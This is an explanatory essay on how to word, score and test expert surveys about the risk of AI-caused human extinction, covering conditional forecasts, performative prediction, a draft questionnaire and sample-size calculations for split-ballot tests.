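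An insurer needs the all-things-considered figure. It will have to pay for a disaster whether or not governments tried to prevent it, so it should account for every response it expects. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a 12% probability gives an expected loss of $120 billion. Ben's 20%, which assumes no response, gives $200 billion, so an insurer that used it would charge two-thirds too much. A government deciding how much emergency food to store also needs the all-things-considered figure.

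A finance ministry that compares AI with pandemics when setting budgets should use the same kind of figure for both. AI will look too dangerous by comparison if its figure assumes that nobody acts while the pandemic figure counts the vaccines that people will probably develop. Even two all-things-considered figures show only how large each risk is. The ministry also needs to know how much its spending would reduce each one, because money may do more good on a smaller risk that is cheap to reduce.

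The best figure for comparing experts is the risk under a societal response stated in the question, reported with the probability of that response. Otherwise, Carla and Ben can appear to agree, and Ann and Ben to disagree, only because they read the question differently.

### Scoring forecasts

People can score an all-things-considered forecast once its date passes. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 12% for a catastrophe by 2050 would score 0.0144 if there was none and 0.7744 if there was one. People can learn little from a single score, and nobody could calculate one after an extinction.

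A no-new-intervention forecast can be scored only if its condition holds. The long baseline question proposed earlier assumes that no government adopts a new law on AI after 1 January 2027, so a single such law anywhere would make the forecast impossible to score.

Even if the condition did hold, the score could mislead. Erik's risk without a response was 16.4% as an interventional figure but only 6.6% as a conditional one. If many forecasters like Erik answered the interventional question honestly, they would look far too pessimistic in the cases that anyone could score, because this kind of scoring is fair only to conditional figures.

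Scoring also affects what forecasters want to say. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail to reward honest conditional forecasts when the forecasts influence events. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20% without a response and 4% with one, but tells the government that it is 60% without one. The alarmed government responds, so nobody scores the 60%. The exaggeration goes unpenalized and even helps the forecaster's score, because the 4% case is easier to predict. An honest forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.038 with a response and 0.16 without one. For forecasts that guide a known decision-maker, one of the paper's remedies is to combine a score for accuracy with a measure of how well things turn out for the decision-maker.

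### Forecasts that change the risk

The forecaster in that example changed the outcome by lying, but an honest forecast can do it too. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every percentage point of published risk alarms people enough to cut the actual risk by half a point. If the published risk is *p*, then:

actual risk = 0.20 − 0.5*p*

| Published risk | Actual risk after publication |
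|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 12.5% |
| 12.5% | 13.75% |
| 13.3% | 13.3% |

Suppose the risk is 20% if no one publishes a forecast, and people's response to a published forecast lowers the risk by half the forecast figure. Publishing 20% then lowers the risk to 10%. Correcting the forecast to 10% reassures people, and the risk rises to 15%. The only forecast that stays true after people have read it satisfies *p* = 0.20 − 0.5*p*. That gives 1.5*p* = 0.20, so *p* is about 13.3%.

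Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast published with authority would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied by distinguishing private predictions, which nobody else sees, from public ones, which can change events. They studied prices, and in the same year Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all concluded that a public prediction can, in principle, allow for its own effect and still come true.

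Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. A prediction rule is performatively stable if it is the most accurate rule for the world that results from using it. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would be more accurate when each is judged in the world that results from using it.

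The stable forecast can differ from the one with the best expected score. In the example above, the stable forecast of 13.3% has an expected Brier score of 0.116. A forecaster seeking the best score would publish 22.5%. The actual risk would then be 8.75%, so the forecast would be far too high, but the expected score would improve to 0.099 because catastrophe would be less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning about the world as it is.

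Steering may sound welcome when it makes a catastrophe less likely. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that when we ask a machine to identify future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. But deliberate exaggeration works only while people believe the forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the correct public forecast depends on how strongly people believe it. If people reacted half as strongly as in the example, the stable figure would be 16%, and a forecaster who expected full belief and published 13.3% would see an actual risk of 16.7%. So even when a stable forecast exists, a forecaster may not know enough about the audience to find it.

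### When a stable forecast exists

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that some forecast will remain accurate after publication if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so only the second condition is in doubt. On a square graph with the published risk along the bottom and the actual risk up the side, a curve can show the actual risk that would follow each published figure. The two are equal wherever the curve meets the diagonal. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal if it stays inside the square.

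If the curve jumps, there may be no stable forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who impose social distancing whenever forecasters put the chance of a large Covid outbreak above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above one half is then wrong because no outbreak happens, and any other forecast is wrong because one does.

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), critics such as Henshel think that people's reactions are rarely continuous, so the 1954 result rarely applies. But a forecaster's uncertainty about the reaction can make the expected risk continuous. Suppose a government will respond if the published AI risk passes some threshold, and the risk is 20% without a response and 4% with one. If the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 15%, the expected risk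 falls smoothly across that range as the published figure rises, and the stable forecast is 10.8%. This figure correctly states the forecaster's beliefs, although the government will either respond or not. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

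*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters who can randomize can always find calibrated forecasts, even when people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast. In the Covid example, they could announce a figure just above one half on a randomly chosen half of occasions and just below it on the rest. Outbreaks would then happen half the time, as forecast. Perdomo warns that calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Such forecasts would be useless to anyone planning for an outbreak. The method also relies on repeated trials, so it can't help with a catastrophe that happens at most once.

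There can also be more than one stable forecast. If a higher published risk never raises the actual risk, a continuous curve crosses the diagonal exactly once, so only one forecast is stable. But predicting a response may make that response more likely. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Suppose five AI companies are all trackers, and each will pause its training if it expects the other four to pause, but not otherwise. If they all believe the forecaster, a forecast that all five will certainly pause comes true, and so does a forecast that certainly none will.

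When several forecasts would each come true if published, a forecaster who picks one is partly choosing the outcome. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) wants to take this choice away from AI systems that answer questions. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true because her investors read them. Under his rule, the system reports the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct however the reader narrows it down. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption, this set is the range between the probability if the system gave no information and the answer that repeated questioning would settle on.

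Repeatedly correcting a forecast doesn't always produce a stable one. In the example with the 13.3% forecast, each correction halves the error. If people reacted three times as strongly, so that the actual risk was 0.35 − 1.5*p* and never below zero, the stable forecast would be 14%. But a forecaster who started at 20% and kept publishing corrections would go to 5%, then 27.5%, and then alternate between 0% and 35% forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of a prediction rule converges if small changes in the rule have small enough effects on the world and the measure of error meets two technical conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of these conditions fails. For a single probability with squared error, the theorem requires that a one-point change in the forecast always moves the actual risk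 by less than one point.

### Should respondents assume that people will act on their answers?

Designers of question-answering AI systems, or oracles, have faced the same question. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Armstrong and O'Rorke, describes an oracle that learns only from occasions when nobody saw its answer. In one experiment it predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course to earn $100 million would earn $130 million if the oracle publicly predicted $100 million, and the only public prediction that would come true is $175 million. Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because that assumption is false once someone reads it.

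His objection matters less for most surveys, because a single survey rarely changes much. If each published point lowered the risk by 0.02 points instead of half a point, publishing 20% would lower it only to 19.6%, a tiny change beside Ord's warning that his estimates could be wrong by a factor of three. Respondents who tried to give the stable figure would also have to guess the survey's result, how many people would believe it and what those people would do. It is simpler to tell them to leave the survey itself out:

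> Answer as if nobody will ever publish this survey's results, but count any other warnings, research and events that you expect to influence governments and companies.

The second sentence is needed because some respondents might otherwise leave out every reaction to warnings about AI, which would push their answers towards a figure that assumes no new intervention.

A government's official risk assessment could have much more influence. The government could ask each expert what the risk would be if it published 5%, and what it would be if it published 20%. In the example, the answers would be 17.5% and 10%, and a straight line through them meets the diagonal, where the published figure equals the resulting risk, at 13.3%. Two hypothetical figures are enough only if the risk changes roughly linearly with the published figure, and experts may find such questions strange.

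Boeken and colleagues offer a way to avoid the problem by forecasting infections both with and without distancing. Both forecasts can stay true after publication, because they affect infections only by changing whether officials impose distancing. Similarly, if publishing an AI forecast changes only the chance of a response, Ben's 20% and 4% remain correct whatever he publishes, although his 12% may not.

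This works for conditional figures only if nothing hidden influences both the response and the danger. Erik's beliefs don't meet this condition, because the difficulty of alignment affects both. Suppose a published report raised his probability of a response from 80% to 90% if alignment is hard, and from 20% to 50% if it is easy. The risk given a response would fall from 13% to 9.3%, because a larger share of the responses would come in futures where alignment is easy. His interventional figures, 16.4% and 6.7%, would stay the same.

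A question about an imposed baseline already tells respondents to assume no societal response, so it needs no instruction about publication. An official body whose forecast is likely to influence governments could lead with the two interventional figures and give the all-things-considered figure beside them, with a note on whether that figure accounts for the effects of its own publication.

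## What would a complete set of questions look like, and how would it be tested?

The questions below are an untested draft. They cover human extinction caused by AI before 2050, and respondents would see them in this order. Two definitions appear on every page of the survey:

> "AI causes human extinction" means that every human being dies before 1 January 2050, and that AI systems, or people using them, cause this. A "large AI system" is one trained with more computation than any system that existed on 1 January 2027.

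The questions follow:

1. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 1 January 2050? Count everything that governments, companies, researchers and the public might do about the danger, weighted by how likely you think it is. Answer as if nobody will ever publish this survey's results.
2. When you answered question 1, what did you expect governments, companies and researchers to do about the danger? One or two sentences are enough. If you had nothing particular in mind, please say so.
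3. What is the probability that both the United States and China have binding limits on large AI systems on 31 December 2035? "Binding limits" means one of two things. Either each country's law forbids companies to release a large AI system until a government body has approved its safety tests, or a treaty forbids both countries and their companies to train one, and inspectors are checking data centres. If humans die out before that date, answer for the day before the disaster began.
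4. Suppose you learn that both countries do have binding limits on that date. What is the probability that the treaty is in force?
5. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 1 January 2050 if you learn that, on 31 December 2035, (a) the treaty is in force, (b) both countries have the approval laws but there is no treaty, or (c) neither is true? Case (c) includes a law in only one country, voluntary promises by companies and limits that come after 2035, as well as no action at all. Your three answers may be the same or different.
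6. Your answers to questions 3 to 5 imply an overall risk of [total]. Your answer to question 1 was [answer]. Would you like to change any of your answers?
7. Now imagine that after 1 January 2027 no government adopts a law, regulation or treaty that mentions artificial intelligence. Those adopted by then stay in force. Safety research keeps the share of AI spending that it had in 2026, and no company announces a delay of more than three months for safety reasons. All of this stays true however dangerous AI turns out to be, so it tells you nothing about the danger. In that world, what is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 1 January 2050?
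8. In the world that question 7 described, could a government adopt a new law on AI in 2030? (Yes, no or not sure.)

Question 1 gives the all-things-considered figure and question 7 the no-new-intervention figure. Questions 3 and 4 give the response probabilities. Hana would answer 40% to question 3 and 12.5% to question 4 to match her earlier answers about a halt and binding rules. The software would then show her revised total of 8.8% in question 6.

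### Why the questions use these words

The event is limited to extinction because an observer could tell whether it had happened. "Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment" would cover more of what worries people, but respondents would have to decide what counts as similar. A survey that also covers disempowerment should use a separate question with its own definition. "Brought this about" is the weakest phrase in the draft. If a government used AI to plan a nuclear war, two people who knew all the facts might disagree about whether the AI or the government caused the deaths.

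All the questions describe the event in the same words, because even a synonym might change the answers. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a survey of American online workers, was designed to test whether people give different estimates when a question says "be wiped out" instead of "go extinct".

Question 2 comes before any description of laws or treaties, so respondents can't take an answer from the later questions. It also invites them to say that they had nothing in mind, since people who feel they must answer may make something up. A respondent may still have counted on regulation without mentioning it, because an open question shows what comes to mind first. Coding the answers also takes time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, left an open question about threats to humanity out of a large survey because it would have taken too long and cost too much, and asked it in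 a separate survey.

The definition of a large AI system uses a date instead of an amount of computation, because few respondents know what a given number of operations means and a number could anchor their answers. The disadvantage is that nobody outside a company knows exactly how much computation it used to train a secret system.

Questions 3 and 4 ask first whether there are any limits and then which kind, to discourage respondents from dividing their probability evenly among three outcomes. Question 5 is worded "if you learn" so that the risks are conditional probabilities, which the software can combine with the probabilities of the societal responses. Question 7 asks about a condition imposed from outside, so the software leaves the answer out of the total.

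In question 7, the phrases "mentions artificial intelligence" and "announces a delay" make the baseline easier to check than the earlier version, because an observer can search the text of laws and company announcements. But the wording leaves out laws that restrict AI without mentioning it and product delays that companies don't announce. The survey would still have to define "safety research".

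### A version for surveys with less room

Many surveys have room for only one question about extinction and one follow-up. They could use these:

> What is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 1 January 2050? Take into account everything that governments, companies and researchers might do about the danger, weighting each response by how likely you think it is. What would your answer be if no government adopted a new law or treaty on AI after 1 January 2027, however dangerous AI turned out to be?

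The second question holds only the law fixed, so that it fits in one sentence. Ben would answer 12% and then 20% if he thinks a serious response can only come from new laws. If he expects companies to provide part of that response without new laws, his second answer will be below 20%. The follow-up therefore measures only what respondents expect from legislation.

A survey that has asked the same silent question for years has a reason to leave it alone, because new wording would break the series. It can add a follow-up with fixed choices:

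> When you answered, which of these was closest to what you had in mind? (a) Nobody does anything new about the danger. (b) Current efforts keep growing at about their present rate. (c) I allowed for whatever people are likely to do. (d) I didn't think about it.

The choices should appear in a random order, except for the last. Answering takes each respondent only a few seconds.

### Two wording problems at the Forecasting Research Institute

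Even careful researchers can write misleading questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has published two cases in which wording or format mattered a great deal.

The first is the public survey in which the median estimate of extinction from any cause changed by a factor of 750,000. The Institute asked 912 college graduates the same questions it had asked forecasters in its 2022 tournament. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The Institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

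The comparison can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of asking for odds, but a further survey provides a clue. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Institute's research director, says his team removed the lowest of the example probabilities and asked again. Several people chose the lowest example that remained. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have meant that the risk was very low.

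Those people were probably using the number loosely, in place of a word like "unlikely". Karger gives another example, recalling an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Two people who both mean "unlikely" may not disagree much, even if one says 15% and the other says 1 in 10 million.

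As of Karger's 2024 interview, the Institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect among them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred. Switching from a no-new-intervention reading to an all-things-considered reading changes Ann and Ben's answer from 20% to 12%, a factor of 1.7. If two versions of a question also differ in format, a researcher will not be able to detect the effect of the response condition.

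The examples might still improve people's answers. Karger asked his interviewer how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. He put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises research showing that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. So people's estimates of extinction may be too high if they are given a plain percentage box, and too low if they are shown a list of tiny probabilities.

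For the draft, a reasonable compromise is a box that accepts decimals and then repeats the answer in the other format, such as "2% is the same as 1 in 50". This gives respondents no example to copy. The conversion may or may not help, so the software should show it to a random half of each group.

The second case is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast of 23% for rapid progress. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025 the Institute reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, and it later corrected the report.

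A forecast of the panel's opinions can be very different from a probability. Someone might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. That person's best forecast of the share is:

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

Reading 21.5% as this person's probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by more than a factor of two. Similarly, in an election forecast, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

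The Institute gave a good reason for asking about the panel. People in 2030 can count the panel's votes even if they disagree about which scenario came true, so the Institute can score the forecasts.

The correction can't show what respondents had in mind when they answered. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and did not repeat at the end what respondents were supposed to estimate. A superforecaster who answered it later admitted he had misread it. If some people gave the probability and others gave the share, the 23% is a mixture of the two. Results are mixed in the same way when some respondents assume no new intervention and others allow for every likely response. The Institute left another question, about students' use of AI, out of its analysis because so many people had misinterpreted it.

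The draft puts the request at the end of question 7, after the description of the baseline, partly for this reason.

### Order, anchoring and pressure to favour action

Two questions about the same event can affect each other's answers. In September 1997 Gallup polled Americans on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was, and among people asked about Gore first, 68% said he was, a gap of 18 points. Among those asked about each man second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, a gap of 3 points. People seem to have adjusted their second answer to be consistent with their first.

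Paired questions about risk could likewise draw answers together, because the first number anchors the second, but they could also push answers apart. Respondents who are asked for the risk with and without safety measures can see that the researchers expect the measures to help, and may feel that giving the same number twice would show they misunderstood the question. The Delphi panel estimated that all 24 of its risks would be lower under "Pragmatic Mitigations" than under "Business as Usual". The experts may have believed that, but a wish to seem reasonable would produce the same result.

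Researchers can measure these effects by asking half the sample the overall question first and the other half the baseline question first. Neither anchoring nor pressure between the two questions can affect the first answers, because respondents haven't yet seen the other question. If the first answers average 12% for the overall question and 17% for the baseline question, the gap is five points. If the same people then answer the other question and the average gap between a person's two answers is eight points, asking both questions has added three points to the gap.

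As another check, a few respondents could see a version of question 5 with a placebo, an extra case that should make no difference, such as both governments renaming their AI agencies. Anyone who lowers their estimate for that case is responding to the form of the question. If the average drop is two points, a reader should subtract about two points from the estimated effect of the real measures.

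Questions that don't depend on one another can be rotated more thoroughly. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,147 people five sets of forecasting questions over several surveys. They used a Latin square, a design in which each set appears equally often in each position. Each person also answered the same two sets in the first and fifth surveys in different formats, so the formats can be compared within one person. The draft's eight questions can't all be rotated, because question 2 has to follow question 1 immediately and the total in question 6 depends on the answers before it. But the response questions (3 to 6) can be swapped with the baseline questions (7 and 8).

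### Fatigue

People drop out of long surveys, and those who stay may be unusual. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts in the 2022 tournament, which ran from June to October. The commenter suspects that the experts who signed up for such an odd project were especially open to unusual ideas, and that this raised their estimates of the risk. One participant wrote that everything took longer than expected, and that a single initial forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes.

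The full draft asks for seven probabilities, a sentence or two of text, and one check, which is far less than the tournament asked for. But questions 3, 5 and 7 each take some reading, and a busy AI researcher may stop at question 3. The overall question comes first so that even people who drop out will have given the figure that most surveys report.

Researchers can also give each person only part of the set. Everyone would answer questions 1 and 2, then a random half would answer the response questions and the rest the baseline questions. The response questions have to stay together because the total has to come from one person's beliefs. This design halves the number of people who answer the response and baseline questions, so it suits large surveys better than small expert panels.

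One tournament participant suggested letting experts focus on questions in their own field. That would save time, but AI researchers would then skip the questions about laws and treaties, and nobody could calculate the overall risk implied by their forecasts.

### Conditions that respondents skip

Some respondents will answer question 7 without taking in the baseline. They may skim it, or find the imagined world so unlikely that they answer about the real one instead. Others may answer a different question, such as the chance that governments do nothing *and* humanity dies out, which is lower than the chance that humanity dies out given that governments do nothing.

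Question 8 should identify most respondents who skimmed the baseline, because the answer is obvious to anyone who read it. Respondents who think the imagined world can change course will also get it wrong. The question won't identify those who remember the condition but ignore it when choosing a number.

The main analysis should include everyone, even people who fail the check. Only people who see the baseline question can fail a check on the baseline, so dropping those who fail can bias a comparison between two wordings. The people left in that group would be more careful readers, on average, than the people in the other group. A second analysis can show what happens when the people who failed are left out.

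If a fifth of respondents ignore the baseline, an eight-point effect will appear as about 6.4 points. Detecting the smaller effect with the same confidence takes about 1.6 times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

### Interviews before the survey

Think-aloud interviews, like the ones that the Delphi researchers held with six people, are the cheapest way to find bad wording.

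Six interviews are too few to reliably catch a confusing phrase. If a fifth of all respondents would misread it, the chance that none of six people does so is 0.8 to the power of six, or 26%. With fifteen people, the chance is under 4%. If only a tenth would misread it, fifteen interviews would still miss the problem about a fifth of the time.

For this draft, the interviewer should ask about the places where misreadings are most likely:

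- What did you picture when you read case (c) in question 5? People may imagine complete inaction.
- In question 7, could a company still pause its own training for a month? The baseline allows it.
- Did your answer to question 7 change because you thought that a world without new laws must be a safe one? That would mean the respondent had taken the condition as evidence.
- What does "safety research" include?

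The interviewees should come from the group that will take the survey, since an AI researcher and a retired teacher may have trouble with different parts of the questions. After changing the wording, the researchers need a few more interviews, because the new wording can cause new problems.

Interviews can show how a few people understand a question, but not how much a wording changes the average answer.

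### A split-ballot test and its size

For that, researchers need a split-ballot test of a silent question against an explicit one:

> Silent: What is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 1 January 2050?
>
> Explicit: the same question, followed by "Count everything that governments, companies, researchers and the public might do about the danger, weighting each response by how likely you think it is."

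Everything else stays the same, including the answer box and the questions before it.

Many people put the risk of extinction at 1% or less and a few put it over 50%, so a handful of high answers can dominate the mean. Odds are easier to compare. A probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, and raising those odds 1.5-fold gives 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14%. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds makes the distribution of answers more symmetrical, and a 1.5-fold change in the odds becomes a difference of 0.405 whatever the starting probability.

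The number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log-odds and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of detecting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With σ at 1.5 and δ at 0.405, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 ÷ 0.164, or about 215 people per group.

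A standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds means that, if the typical answer is 10%, about two-thirds of people answer between 2.4% and 33%. Answers from the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 probably varied more. Their median for the general extinction wording was 5%, and one in twenty answered 70% or more, which would fit a standard deviation of about 2.3. The table gives the number of people per group for both standard deviations.

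| Standard deviation of log-odds | To detect a 1.25-fold shift | To detect a 1.5-fold shift | To detect a 2-fold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 710 | 215 | 74 |
| 2.3 | 1,668 | 506 | 173 |

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI had 1,489 answers to its extinction question in 2024, so a survey of that size could run the test with two groups of 506. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a little over 300 experts, enough for two groups of 150. Groups of that size could detect a shift no smaller than 1.6-fold, and even that only if the standard deviation is about 1.5.

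Researchers can use a smaller sample if they ask everyone the same question, such as the risk of extinction from nuclear war, before dividing them into groups. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. If the correlation between the AI and nuclear answers were 0.6, adjusting for the nuclear answer would remove 36% of the variance in the AI answers and cut the 215 to about 138. The nuclear question might also anchor the AI answers, but it would do so in both groups.

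The size of the shift depends on how many people misread the silent question. Ann's 20% and Ben's 12% differ 1.8-fold in odds, so if everyone with their beliefs read the silent question as Ann does, 97 people per group would be enough. If only a quarter did, the average difference in log-odds would be a quarter as large, and the test would need about 1,540 people per group. The third group proposed earlier, which assumes no new intervention, would help here because its answers would be far from the silent ones. About 170 people per group would be enough to show that difference.

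The confidence interval is more useful than a significance test alone, because finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the wordings are equivalent. With 215 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 1.33 on either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 1.0, meaning no shift, the interval runs from 0.75 to 1.33, which rules out a 1.5-fold shift.

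Answers of 0% have no log-odds, so the researchers have to replace them with a small number. Using 0.01% instead of 0.5% lowers the log-odds of each of these answers by 3.9. If the share of zeros were 5 percentage points higher in one group than in the other, that choice alone would change the difference between the groups' average log-odds by about 0.2, half the shift that the test is designed to detect. The researchers should choose a rule before they see the data and report whether a different rule changes the result.

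Log-odds are suitable for testing whether the wording matters. But the formula for estimating the share of people who assumed no societal response works only with mean probabilities. Comparing means requires a larger sample when a few answers are very high.

### What to publish

Readers need the exact wording respondents saw, including definitions, answer formats and any example probabilities. They also need the question order, the number of people who saw each version, and the number who dropped out at each point. Critics found the mistake in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question because the Forecasting Research Institute had printed the full question in its report. The Institute also described its interview process in an appendix to its study of conditional trees, which lets others judge how the questions came about.

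A report should also state how many respondents gave incoherent answers, before and after they had a chance to revise them. Three checks are enough for this draft:

- The overall risk in question 1 must lie between the lowest and highest of the three risks in question 5, whatever the response probabilities.
- None of the three products that make up the total can exceed the answer to question 1. Hana's original answers broke this rule.
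- The total should be close to the answer to question 1, for example within a fifth of the larger number, which allows for rounding.

Answers that break either of the first two rules are contradictory, but answers that break the third by a small margin may only be imprecise. A respondent can give a lower answer to question 7 than to question 1 without contradiction. They may think that governments would make things worse by racing each other, or they may have missed the condition, and question 8 helps to tell which.

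If 40% of respondents gave incoherent answers at first and 10% did after revising, the revised answers deserve more trust, but the overall question probably needs rewriting. If most people resolved the conflict by changing their answer to question 1 to match the total, the report should also mention that, because some of them may have accepted the software's number without thinking about it.

Each estimate should appear in the same sentence as the societal response it assumes, so that a journalist who copies the sentence copies the assumption too. For a panel whose members all thought like Ben, the summary might read: "The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2050 at 12%, counting the responses they expect, and at 20% if nobody takes any new action after 2026."
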